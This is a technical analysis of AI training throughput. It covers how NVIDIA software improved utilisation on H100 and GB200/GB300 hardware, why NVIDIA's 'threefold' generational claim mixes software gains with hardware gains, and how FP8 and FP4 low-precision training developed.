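Attention is a small part of most training runs, so throughput depends mainly on other kernels and on communication between chips. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the clearest record of how throughput changed on fixed hardware. It compares successive versions of NVIDIA's training software on the same model and 128 H100s. Between January and December 2024, MFU rose from 34% to 54% in BF16 and from 29.5% to 39.5% in FP8.

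NVIDIA measured these figures itself, running its own benchmark scripts on its internal Eos cluster. Microsoft got comparable results when it ran NVIDIA's scripts on up to 1,024 H100s in its Azure cloud, but it rents out those chips, so it also has an interest in a good score.

### GPT-3 on 128 chips

The benchmark trains GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, with NVIDIA's NeMo Megatron framework. Four chips in a server split each matrix between them (tensor parallelism). Eight of these four-chip groups each hold a different stretch of the model's layers (pipeline parallelism), so one copy of the model occupies 32 chips. Four copies process different texts and combine their results after every step (data parallelism). Each server has eight chips, but splitting each matrix eight ways instead of four would narrow the pieces from 3,072 entries to 1,536, and the chips would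 do fewer operations per byte moved.

Each step covers 256 texts of 2,048 tokens, about 524,000 tokens in all. NVIDIA's *NeMo GPT3 175B Pretrain 25.04 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025) lists the step time behind the last BF16 figure, 8.309 seconds. At 2.20 × 10¹⁵ operations per text, this gives:

MFU = (256 × 2.20 × 10¹⁵) / (8.309 × 128 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 53.5%

The middle row below comes from a table that NVIDIA published for version 24.11 of the software (the numbers stand for year and month).

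| Software | BF16 MFU | BF16 TFLOP/s per chip | FP8 MFU | FP8 TFLOP/s per chip | FP8 speed relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34% | 336 | 29.5% | 584 | 1.7× |
| November 2024 | 49.9% | 494 | 37.6% | 743 | 1.5× |
| December 2024 | 53.5% | 530 | 39.5% | 782 | 1.5× |

Patel and Nishball particularly credit NVIDIA's cuDNN and cuBLAS teams, which wrote better fused kernels around the H100's own matrix instruction, and its NCCL team, which wrote communication routines that occupy fewer SMs. Fused kernels combine several operations to reduce trips to memory. The communication routines run on the same SMs as the model's arithmetic, so using fewer SMs for communication leaves more for computation.

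GPT-3 may be a favourable case. NVIDIA puts the 2024 gain from NeMo software at 25% for its platform overall, compared with 57% in BF16 and 34% in FP8 for GPT-3.

The H100's peak throughput is twice as high in FP8 as in BF16. The actual advantage shrank during 2024 because BF16 software improved more. FP8 speeds up the matrix multiplications but not the rest of the step. If FP8 exactly halves matrix multiplication time, the December step times (8.31 seconds in BF16 and 5.63 in FP8) imply that matrix multiplication takes 5.4 seconds of the BF16 step and everything else takes 2.9. BF16 matrix multiplication would then run at 83% of its peak, about as fast as good kernels get, and other work would fill more than half of the FP8 step. This split is rough, since FP8 also requires conversions between formats. A forecaster who applied the 54% utilization from BF16 to the FP8 peak would overstate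 FP8 throughput by 37%.

### The plateau

Patel and Nishball also tracked Llama 3 8B, a Meta model small enough to need no tensor or pipeline parallelism. Its training speed improved only slightly from November 2024 to April 2025. NVIDIA's published tables cover the model over a longer period. The figures below are tokens per second per H100 in FP8 training, calculated where necessary from the total for all chips.

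| Software version | Llama 3 8B, 8 chips | Llama 3 70B, 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 24.05 | 11,808 | 1,449 |
| 24.09 | 13,555 | |
| 24.12 | 13,882 | |
| 25.09 | 14,079 | 1,619 |
| 25.11 | 14,451 | 1,602 |
| 26.02 | | 1,621 |
| 26.04 | | 1,633 |

The small model gained 15% between NVIDIA's May 2024 and September 2024 versions, partly because NVIDIA changed how it divided the work among the chips. Over the next 14 months it gained less than 7%. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 8B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025) was last modified in April 2025 but uses software from December 2024. If Patel and Nishball dated their points by publication, their plateau may cover only about three months of software development. The later rows, from NVIDIA's *Performance* page and its April 2026 update, are therefore better evidence that progress had slowed. By August 2026, NVIDIA's result tables no longer included the H100.

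The plateau applies to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Software for mixture-of-experts models was still changing much more. The throughput of Qwen3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, rose from 5,113 to 9,058 tokens per second per H100 between version 26.02 and a minor update to it, with the same listed settings. Some of that gain may have been a recovery from an earlier decline, because a September 2025 version had reached 10,494 with a method that lets overloaded experts discard tokens. After the update, the model still ran at only 208 TFLOP/s, or 11% of the FP8 peak. The lag thus depends on the model's design as well as on the chip, and a new design can cause a new lag on a chip that is three years old.

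### How long the lag lasted

Patel and Nishball give inconsistent dates for the start of mass deployment. They describe January 2024 as one year after it, which implies January 2023, and April 2025 as 23 months after it, which implies May 2023.

If the lag is defined as ending when throughput reaches 90% of its eventual level, Llama 3 8B reached that point between May and September 2024. GPT-3 in BF16 had reached it by November 2024, if the December figure is close to its final level. The lag for dense models was therefore between 12 months (May 2023 to May 2024) and 22 months (January 2023 to November 2024). Counting from the first H100 systems in October 2022 raises the upper end to 25 months.

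### Llama 3 405B in the benchmark and at Meta

Patel and Nishball's benchmark of Llama 3 405B reached a BF16 MFU of about 54% on 576 to 2,304 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's own training run reached 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384. Training the model required 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 16,384 chips 67 days without interruption at Meta's 400 TFLOP/s per chip, or 50 days at the benchmark's 54%.

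Some of the difference comes from pipeline parallelism. At the start of each step, the chips that hold the later layers wait for the first results to arrive, and at the end the chips that hold the early layers run out of work. If P is the number of pipeline stages, V the number of separate pieces of the model that each stage holds, and M the number of small batches that pass through the pipeline per step, the idle time relative to the working time is:

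idle time / working time = (P − 1) / (V × M)

NVIDIA used 9 stages, 7 pieces per stage and 63 small batches for its benchmark. Meta used 16 stages, and its description of how it distributed the 126 layers implies 8 pieces per stage. If each small batch held one text, Meta's number of small batches (M) was 32 on 8,192 chips and 16 on 16,384.

| Run | Chips | Tokens per chip per step | Idle time added by the pipeline | BF16 MFU |
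|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA benchmark | 2,304 | 3,584 | 1.8% | 54.5% |
| Meta | 8,192 | 2,048 | 5.9% | 43% |
| Meta | 16,384 | 1,024 | 11.7% | 41% |

Without the idle time, both of Meta's runs would have reached about 46%, so the pipeline explains nearly the whole drop from 43% to 41%. This agrees with Meta's explanation that each copy of the model had half as much work per step, because Meta doubled the number of chips but kept the number of tokens per step constant. NVIDIA's benchmark increases the batch in proportion to the number of chips. On 16,384 chips, it would process 59 million tokens per step, 3.5 times Meta's 16 million. A real run can't enlarge its batch so freely, because beyond some size the extra text in each step contributes little to learning.

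That leaves about 10 percentage points between the benchmark and Meta's run. Meta's older software may account for part of the gap, since Meta had finished its run by July 2024 and NVIDIA's table uses software from that September. NVIDIA also trained on synthetic data, whereas Meta's training text consisted of documents of varying length, which gave some chips more attention work than others. Another two points may come from NVIDIA's formula, which counts attention in full. Halving the attention term to reflect causal attention lowers NVIDIA's figure from 54.5% to 52.4%.

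When Meta extended the model's texts from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, MFU fell to 38%. Slow attention kernels are a more likely cause than the communication needed for ring attention, to which Patel and Nishball attribute the drop, because at this length causal attention adds about two thirds to the operations in the rest of the model. In ring attention, chips pass keys and values around in a circle while they compute. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's chips instead collected all the keys and values before computing attention, and Meta considered the overhead negligible.

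MFU also excludes the time when a run is not training. Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory. NVIDIA's benchmark does not capture such interruptions because it stops after 50 steps and uses only the time of the last one. In a forecast, these losses belong under training time rather than utilisation.

### Why larger clusters lose throughput

MFU falls slightly as the cluster grows, even when the batch grows with it. From 128 to 2,048 chips, GPT-3's MFU fell from 53.5% to 52.4% in BF16 and from 39.5% to 37.3% in FP8. Patel and Nishball found the same pattern for Llama 3 70B between 64 and 2,048 chips, where MFU fell from 54.5% to 53.7% in BF16 and from 38.1% to 35.5% in FP8. FP8 presumably loses more because its arithmetic finishes sooner, which leaves less time for communication in the background.

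Communication also gets slower with distance. Chips in the same server have a very fast direct link, while those in different servers share a network. In Meta's cluster, groups of 3,072 chips could exchange data at full speed, but the links between groups had only a seventh of the capacity needed for full speed. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism, which requires the most communication, inside the server and ran data parallelism, which can fetch data in advance, over the longer routes. In each step, all chips also wait for the slowest one. The processors that launch the kernels add further delays, which NVIDIA reduced by launching many operations with one command.

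The losses from adding chips are larger if the task stays the same size. MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite, times how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. In June 2023, NVIDIA needed 64.3 minutes for the GPT-3 test on 512 H100s. A year later, it was 27% faster on 512 chips, which implies about 51 minutes, and it took 3.4 minutes on 11,616 chips. The large cluster therefore used about 39,500 chip-minutes and the small one 25,900, so each chip in the large cluster was 66% as productive. In Fierce Network's *Software tweaks are Nvidia’s secret AI sauce*, NVIDIA's Salvator calls the scaling on this test linear, but he compares 11,616 chips in 2024 with 3,584 chips running 2023 software, so a year of software improvements offset the loss from scale.

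### The first year and private software

The SemiAnalysis series starts about a year after deployment, so its 34% is not the MFU at launch. MLPerf results cover part of that first year. On the GPT-3 test, NVIDIA reached 797 TFLOP/s per H100 in November 2023, about 10% more than in June, and 904 in June 2024. By November 2024, NVIDIA was 1.3 times as fast as in its first submission. These runs used FP8 for many layers, and the first reached about 36% of the FP8 peak. The only results from before June 2023 are for smaller models. NVIDIA sped up their training on a single server by up to 17% in half a year.

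The MLPerf results also show how much the lag depends on expertise. In January 2024, the standard benchmark ran at 584 TFLOP/s in FP8, 27% below what NVIDIA's specialists had achieved two months earlier. It reached 782 TFLOP/s, close to the specialists' result, only in December 2024. The two tests differ in cluster size and settings, but NVIDIA had published the code for its submissions, so a skilled team could have had much of this speed a year before it became standard.

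Little is known about how fast the leading laboratories trained in the same period, because they write much of their own software and seldom publish MFU. Meta, which did publish its MFU, built its own pipeline schedule and modified NVIDIA's communication library. Other users may have been slower than the benchmark. Patel and Nishball note that many train in plain PyTorch, which at any given time lacks some of NeMo's optimisations. They also found that one of Google's older H100 cloud offerings had MFU 10% below average for models of about 70 billion parameters.

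## Training on GB200 and GB300 racks, 2025 to 2026

By August 2025, software for dense models on the H100 had almost stopped improving, but nobody had yet completed a large training run on its successor, the GB200 NVL72 rack. Patel and Nishball reported that the software was still too immature and the racks too unreliable for even the most advanced AI laboratories and cloud companies to do so.

The 72 GPUs in a rack communicate over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection, through a copper backplane. The backplanes failed even after extensive testing, and operators complained about the tools for finding the faults. A bad connection disturbs a much larger group of GPUs than it would in an H100 server, where NVLink joins only 8.

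With networking and storage, a rack cost about $3.9 million, or $54,000 per GPU. Patel and Nishball estimated that a GB200 cost about 1.6 times as much as an H100, including power and other running costs, so it had to be at least 1.6 times as fast to pay off. It already was in short benchmarks. With version 25.07 of its NeMo software, NVIDIA trained the dense model Llama 3.1 405B 2.2 times as fast per GPU on GB200s as on H100s, though it used 128 GB200s and 1,024 H100s. At that ratio, a GB200 rack could lose a quarter of its time to faults and still be cheaper per token than H100s. Benchmark speed therefore probably did not hold companies back. A long run needs thousands of GPUs to keep working together for weeks.

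OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, is the first model known to have been trained entirely on these racks. NVIDIA says that OpenAI trained and served it on GB200 NVL72 systems, and Neowin, citing OpenAI's announcement, reports the same. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, used GB200 racks and older Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation), but NVIDIA does not specify which hardware was used for training. The first large runs therefore probably took place between August 2025 and early 2026. Neither company gave the number of GPUs or the MFU.

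### Why mixture-of-experts models strain the connections

NVIDIA's main benchmark for the racks is DeepSeek-V3, an open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. In 58 of its 61 layers, a small network called a router chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token.

All the experts have to be in memory, so engineers spread them over many GPUs (expert parallelism). If 64 GPUs share the experts, each holds four per layer, and most of the experts a token needs are on other GPUs. The GPUs send each token's vector to its experts and collect the results, then do the same with gradients in the backward pass. This exchange is called an all-to-all, because every GPU may have to send data to every other. It happens in every expert layer, and the next step can't start until it finishes.

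A rough calculation shows how much data this involves. A DeepSeek-V3 token vector has 7,168 entries, which take 2 bytes each in BF16:

8 experts × 7,168 entries × 2 bytes × 4 transfers × 58 layers ≈ 27 MB per token

At the GB300's June 2026 speed of 6,304 tokens per second, each GPU would send about 170 GB per second. NVLink can carry 900 GB per second in each direction, but the network between racks carries only 100 GB per second per GPU. The expert traffic therefore has to stay inside the rack. The 170 GB estimate is somewhat high, because good software sends a token only once to a server that holds several of its experts, and some transfers can use 8-bit numbers.

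On H100s, a group of 64 GPUs spans eight servers, so most of the traffic crosses the slower network between them. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) says the standard all-to-all would take nearly half of each training step in this arrangement.

The B200 is nearly the same chip as the GB200 but sits in servers of eight. In April 2026, NVIDIA measured 732 TFLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on B200s and 1,090 on GB200s, about 1.5 times as much. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has no experts, the GB200 had been only 5% faster in version 25.07. The larger NVLink group therefore accounts for most of the GB200's advantage on DeepSeek-V3.

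### What the software had to change

Megatron Core, the NVIDIA library behind these results, originally linked how it split a model's experts across GPUs to how it split the attention layers. Splitting the attention matrices saves memory, but splitting the experts' already small matrices makes the multiplications inefficient. NVIDIA's engineers separated the two layouts so that each expert could stay whole on one GPU. They also wrote HybridEP, a communication library that uses the rack's NVLink connections for the all-to-all exchange between GPUs.

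Once communication was much faster, the CPU that launches the GPU's kernels became the main bottleneck. A mixture-of-experts model needs more kernels than a dense one for the same amount of arithmetic. How much work each expert gets also depends on the router's choices, which the GPU computes during the step. The CPU had to wait for this information before launching the next kernels, which left the GPU idle.

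CUDA graphs, which launch many kernels with one command, reduce this overhead, but they normally require fixed sizes. In March 2026, Megatron Core's benchmark used them for attention and routing but still launched the experts' kernels separately. NVIDIA later wrote kernels that read the sizes from GPU memory, which removed the CPU from this part of the step. Together with fused kernels and CUDA graphs, this made DeepSeek-V3 training over 8% faster in NVIDIA's preparation for the MLPerf benchmark.

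Even with optimised software, much of training time goes to operations other than matrix multiplication, the main work of tensor cores. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of training time for Llama 3 405B but less than half for DeepSeek-V3. Sorting tokens by expert and routing them add about 9% to a layer's time.

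### Throughput from July 2025 to August 2026

The results in the table come from NVIDIA's archive, its current benchmark pages, and the Megatron Core report. All are NVIDIA's own measurements, in TFLOP/s per GPU, for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs with 4,096-token sequences and 8-bit formats.

| Software | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 relative to GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.07 | 606 | | |
| 25.09 | 899 | | |
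| 25.11 | 1,003 | 1,088 | 1.08× |
| 26.02 | 1,028 | 1,199 | 1.17× |
| Megatron Core report, March 2026 | 1,048 | 1,233 | 1.18× |
| 26.04 | 1,090 | 1,290 | 1.18× |
| 26.06 | 1,280 | 1,640 | 1.28× |
| 26.08 | 1,276 | 1,635 | 1.28× |

Two rows differ from the rest: version 25.09 let overloaded experts discard tokens, which saves work, and the 25.11 runs left out multi-token prediction, an extra part of the model that predicts tokens further ahead. Because of this omission, the GB300's gain from November 2025 to June 2026 is 51% in operations per second but 45% in tokens per second.

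The GB200 gained 66% in the first four months, 9% in the next five and 17% in the two after that. NVIDIA's August 2026 results show no further gain, but two flat months are weak evidence of a plateau, since a jump followed the slow progress before April.

If 1,280 TFLOP/s is close to the GB200's final speed, software passed 90% of that speed between April and June 2026. Counting from the first quarter of 2025, the lag was 13 to 17 months. The GB300 passed 90% of its best result in the same period, but its results start only in November 2025. It could reuse much of the GB200's software, and its first result was higher than the GB200's at the time.

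As with Qwen3 30B on the H100, some of this lag comes from the model rather than the chip. Between version 25.07 and the March 2026 report, DeepSeek-V3 training became 66% faster on the H100 and 74% faster on the GB200. Both comparisons keep the number format and GPU count constant, although engineers made different changes on the two chips.

Dense models had less room to improve. On GB200s, Llama 3 70B trained at 4,066 tokens per second per GPU with version 25.07 and 4,357 with an update to version 26.02, a gain of 7%. In July 2025, the same racks with the same software release thus trained Llama 3 70B at close to its later speed, but another model at less than half its later speed.

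### The claim of a threefold gain in one generation

NVIDIA announced a record of 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300, 2.7 times the 606 it listed for the GB200, and called this "~3x higher delivered throughput per GPU in a single generation". NVIDIA says the GB200 figure comes from "earlier" results. It was about a year old, and training on the GB200 had become much faster since.

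The announcement does not state the number format of the record run. It was almost certainly MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which every block of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor, because NVIDIA's June 2026 benchmarks list nearly the same result in that format. The 606 comes from a simpler 8-bit format with one scaling factor per matrix, but the GB200 reached 601 in MXFP8 with the same software, so the format hardly matters. Several other settings changed:

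| | GB200, 25.07 | GB200, 26.06 | GB300, 26.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFLOP/s per GPU | 606 | 1,280 | 1,640 |
| GPUs | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Texts per step | 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| GPUs sharing each attention matrix | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pipeline stages | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Pieces of the model per stage | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| GPUs sharing the experts | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| Idle time added by the pipeline | 4.7% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

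The last row uses the pipeline formula from the H100 section. The better pipeline settings explain only about 3% of the GB200's improvement. Larger steps also spread fixed work, such as updating the parameters, over more tokens, and no longer splitting the attention matrices reduces communication. NVIDIA did not publish tests that change one setting at a time, so there is no way to tell how much of the remaining gain came from settings and how much from better code.

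The GB200's result from June 2026 makes it possible to separate the chips from everything else:

1,648 / 606 = (1,280 / 606) × (1,640 / 1,280) × (1,648 / 1,640)

2.72 ≈ 2.11 × 1.28 × 1.005

Software and settings made the GB200 2.11 times as fast, and the GB300 was 1.28 times as fast as the improved GB200. Software and settings account for three quarters of the claimed gain on a logarithmic scale, which allows the two speedups to be added.

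The March 2026 figures give an even smaller hardware advantage of 1.18. The comparison is cleaner in one respect, because both racks used the same format, number of GPUs, batch size and division of the model. Two settings still differed. The GB200 had to recompute some intermediate results to save memory, and only the GB300 overlapped expert communication with computation. The GB300's extra memory makes it easier to avoid recomputation and to overlap communication, so it is reasonable to count both differences as part of the hardware advantage.

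After March, new software helped the GB300 more than the GB200, which raised the ratio to 1.28. The MLPerf times that Wccftech lists give a ratio of about 1.4 for DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 and 4,096 GPUs, although MLPerf lets participants choose different formats and settings for each system. No matched comparison gives a ratio near 2.7.

The GB300 still outperforms the GB200 by more than its peak suggests, because the two chips have about the same dense FP8 peak. NVIDIA lists 279 GB of memory for the GB300, while the Megatron Core report lists 192 GB for the GB200. The GB300 also computes exponentials faster, which speeds up attention. A forecaster who counts chips by their 8-bit peak would expect almost no improvement from the GB300.

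### How much of the peak the racks reach

The GB300's dense FP8 peak is about 5,000 TFLOP/s, twice its BF16 peak. According to PyTorch, Blackwell's tensor cores run MXFP8 at the full FP8 rate, so the record of 1,648 TFLOP/s is 33% of peak. The GB200 reached 12% of its peak with version 25.07 and 26% in June 2026. A forecaster who assumed 40% of the FP8 peak for this model in mid-2025 would have overstated its training speed on the GB200 by a factor of 3.3.

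Dense models come closer to peak throughput. In April 2026, Llama 3.1 405B trained on the GB300 at 2,443 TFLOP/s in MXFP8, or 49% of peak. DeepSeek-V3's 33% may still rise, but its smaller matrices and extra communication make it unlikely to reach 49% on this hardware. It needs far fewer operations per token than a dense model of the same size, so its lower utilization does not make it a worse model to train.

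NVIDIA's benchmark also forces an even distribution of tokens among the experts, whereas the router in a real run overloads some experts and leaves others idle. The benchmark run uses only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, because it divides them into groups of 64 or 32 that must stay within one rack. A run on 256 GPUs therefore needs four racks, which contain 288. The remaining 32 GPUs can do other work or serve as spares. If they serve only as spares, counting them lowers the record from 33% of peak to 29%.

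Adding racks seems to slow each GPU only slightly, at least up to moderate sizes. NVIDIA reports that Megatron Core keeps 98.5% of its speed per GPU when a DeepSeek-V3 run grows from 256 to 1,024 GPUs.

### TorchTitan and JAX

Megatron Core is NVIDIA's own library, and other training software was much slower to catch up. TorchTitan is PyTorch's library for large training runs, and JAX is Google's framework. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* gives the start and end points of NVIDIA's charts for DeepSeek-V3 on GB300 racks.

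| Software | Earlier result | Mid-2026 result | Gain | Mid-2026 share of Megatron Core's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchTitan | 199 TFLOP/s | 1,197 TFLOP/s | 6.0× | 73% |
| JAX | 418 tokens per second | 4,082 tokens per second (1,025 TFLOP/s) | 9.8× | 62% |

Much of these gains comes from low starting points. TorchTitan's 199 TFLOP/s is 4% of the FP8 peak, and Mujtaba (2026) describes it in *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training* as a baseline without any optimisations. A competent team would not have trained a large model that way, so the sixfold gain overstates the improvement for actual users.

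A separate experiment by PyTorch and the cloud company Nebius, on 256 B200s, improved on such a baseline, which reached 651 tokens per second in BF16. PyTorch's standard all-to-all is designed for transfers whose sizes are known in advance, so it is poorly suited to a router that keeps changing where tokens go. Replacing it with DeepEP, DeepSeek's communication library, raised the speed by 32% to 859 tokens per second. Using MXFP8 for the experts' matrix multiplications raised it to 918. The rest of the model stayed in BF16, because PyTorch's compiler could not yet combine MXFP8 with tensor parallelism in those layers.

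The configuration also recomputed all intermediate results in the backward pass, which adds about a third more operations that don't count as useful work. Version 25.07 of NVIDIA's own software had already reached 1,640 tokens per second on B200s, though on texts half as long.

JAX started even lower, at 418 tokens per second in January 2026, which is about 105 TFLOP/s, or 2% of the peak. An H100 running Megatron Core trained the same model more than three times as fast, at 1,412 tokens per second. NVIDIA attributes the whole JAX gain to software but doesn't list the individual changes, so it is unclear how much came from new kernels, better communication or fixing an unsuitable configuration. Laboratories that use JAX may have had faster private code.

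By mid-2026, TorchTitan was about as fast as Megatron Core had been in February, and JAX was still slightly slower than Megatron Core had been in November 2025. Using either one instead of Megatron Core could therefore add several months to the lag for users of the public versions.

### Build-out time and software lag

Slow software was only one reason the new racks contributed little training compute at first. Factories, suppliers and construction crews can deliver only a limited amount each month, so installing a generation of racks takes many months, and in some cases about two years, even if the software is ready. Difficult parts, such as cooling and cabling, may delay the first racks, but limited monthly capacity spreads out the rest. GB200 racks first appeared in 2024, while the largest sites built around them date from 2026.

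Each kind of delay affects a different term in the equation for training compute. Delays in manufacturing racks or constructing data centres reduce the number of installed chips. Backplane faults reduce the time those chips spend on useful work. Slow kernels and communication reduce utilisation. A forecaster who starts from chip sales and estimates a single "Blackwell delay" from the date of the first large model will combine all of these effects, and may count the build-out delay twice if the chip numbers already allow for it.

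A gradual build-out also reduces the effect of immature software, because engineers can improve the software on the early racks before most of the others are built. Suppose a company installs racks at a constant rate for two years and the software matures abruptly after one. Half of the racks are in place by then, but they have been running for only six months on average, so only a quarter of the rack-months in the two years fall in the period of immature software. If the company installed every rack on the first day, the share would be half.

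Reliability is harder to track than throughput because operators rarely publish how often their racks fail. By the time of MLPerf Training 6.0, CoreWeave, a cloud company, could run the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark on 8,192 GPUs in GB300 racks. Before the run, its software checked that the firmware matched across racks, network cards and switches, and continuously tested the health of the hardware. But the benchmark took only about two minutes, so it is weak evidence of how often a run lasting several weeks would stop. GPT-5.3-Codex is better evidence that the racks had become usable for real training, although OpenAI has not said how much time it lost to faults.

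## Lower-precision number formats, FP8 and FP4

Much of the growth in advertised peak throughput comes from narrower number formats. The B200's BF16 peak is 2.3 times the H100's. Its FP4 peak is 9.1 times the H100's BF16 peak, but a factor of four comes from the change of format. Using the B200's sparse FP4 peak raises the ratio to 18.

The peaks below are NVIDIA's own, per GPU and in TFLOP/s. All are dense except those in the last column.

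| Accelerator | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | BF16 with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | none | none | 624 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 1,979 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |

The H100's sparse BF16 rate equals its dense FP8 rate, so "1,979 TFLOP/s" could mean either if the format and sparsity aren't given. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that performance in 16-bit formats has grown 36% a year. A fourfold gain takes four and a half years at that rate, but a chip maker can advertise a fourfold gain as soon as its tensor cores support FP4.

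Programs benefit from the higher peak throughput only if models still learn properly with much coarser numbers. Getting them to do so is a research problem, which takes time on top of what engineers need to write the kernels.

### Rounding and shared scale factors

A floating-point number has a sign, exponent bits that set its range and fraction bits that set its precision. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. The most common version of FP8 has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits, and its largest value is 448. FP4 has 2 exponent bits and 1 fraction bit, so it can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

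The numbers in a model span a far wider range than these formats can represent, so software divides them by a scale factor before rounding and multiplies by the same factor afterwards. With one factor for a whole matrix, a single very large entry would make most of the others round to zero. Block scaling reduces this problem by giving each small group of numbers its own factor. In MXFP8 and MXFP4, 32 numbers share a factor, which must be a power of two. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's own 4-bit format, 16 numbers share a factor stored in FP8, and the whole matrix has an additional 32-bit factor. Including the block factors, NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number.

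Suppose an NVFP4 block contains 9, 4, 2 and 0.3, and 9 is its largest entry. The scale factor maps the largest entry to 6, so the factor is 9 / 6 = 1.5. If the block also contained an outlier of 90, the factor would rise to 15.

| Original | Divided by 1.5 | Nearest FP4 value | Result | Result with the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
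| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even without the outlier, two of the four numbers are off by 12.5%, compared with at most 0.39% in BF16. MXFP4 would have to round the factor up from 1.5 to 2, which would turn the 9 into 8 and leave the largest FP4 value unused.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report by NVIDIA, combines several remedies. One is a Hadamard transform, which spreads outliers across neighboring values by replacing numbers with scaled sums and differences of each other. For example, the pair 90 and 2 becomes 92/√2 and 88/√2, or about 65 and 62. If software transforms both inputs of a matrix multiplication, the transforms cancel in the product.

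Stochastic rounding prevents errors from building up in one direction. In the example, 2.67 would round to 3 two thirds of the time and to 2 otherwise, so the average is correct. NVIDIA uses stochastic rounding only for gradients, where a small bias repeated over many steps can derail training. For weights, it uses blocks of 16 by 16. With blocks of 1 by 16, the backward pass would round the same weights differently from the forward pass, because it reads the weight matrix in the other direction.

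### FP8 training from the H100 to DeepSeek-V3

The first H100 systems shipped in October 2022 with FP8 tensor cores, and NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library supported FP8 training. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the first open-source large model trained in FP8 was DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, 26 months after those systems shipped.

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and wrote its own training software. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the usual practice of using one scale factor per matrix made FP8 training very sensitive to outliers. DeepSeek used a separate factor for every 128 activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers) and for every 128 by 128 block of weights. The H800's tensor cores could not apply these factors, so DeepSeek's kernels applied them on the general arithmetic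 units.

The tensor cores also kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up FP8 products. In DeepSeek's test with random matrices, sums of 4,096 products had errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernels therefore moved the partial sums to 32-bit registers after every 128 products. One group of threads could do this while another used the tensor cores. DeepSeek also kept attention, the embeddings, the output layer and the routers in BF16 or 32 bits.

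To measure the effect of lower precision on accuracy, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens. Their loss, the prediction error that training minimises, stayed within 0.25% of the loss from training in BF16. DeepSeek considers this difference within the normal randomness of training.

A later revision of *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that DeepSeek's need for custom kernels confirms that earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to save money. Closed laboratories may have solved these problems sooner. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format of only 272 of 837 notable models. In that sample, FP16 (an older 16-bit format) and BF16 each took about three years to reach half of new models, and Epoch AI projected that FP8 could become standard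 by around 2028. It also found that early models in a new format tend to use unusually large amounts of training compute, so the leading laboratories probably switch earlier than average.

### FP4 training from Blackwell to Nemotron 3 Ultra

Blackwell's tensor cores apply block scale factors themselves, which removed one of DeepSeek's difficulties, but training remained fragile. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (Anand and Su, June 2025) reported consistent instabilities with block-scaled formats and ways to reduce them.

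NVIDIA published its NVFP4 method in September 2025, about six months after researchers outside the company began using B200s. It used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The model's loss was less than 1% above that of an FP8 version for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% above it at the end. The two versions scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% for FP4 and 62.62% for FP8), but the FP4 version's average coding score was lower, at 56.7% compared with 59.5%. Training diverged when NVIDIA put every linear layer into FP4, so it kept 16% of them, mostly near the end of the network, in BF16.

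NVIDIA then used the method for models it released. *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens. FP4 rounded many small numbers to zero, and by the end of the run 7% of the model's parameters had a gradient of exactly zero. In a test on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16. NVIDIA also tried switching Nemotron 3 Super to MXFP8 late in training, which improved the loss but not the benchmark scores.

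Nemotron 3 Ultra followed in June 2026, with 550 billion parameters (55 billion active) and 20 trillion training tokens. Its training took 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual approximation, about a sixth of the compute for Llama 3 405B. Much of the model stayed in higher precision, including the last 15% of the network and the layers that produce queries, keys and values.

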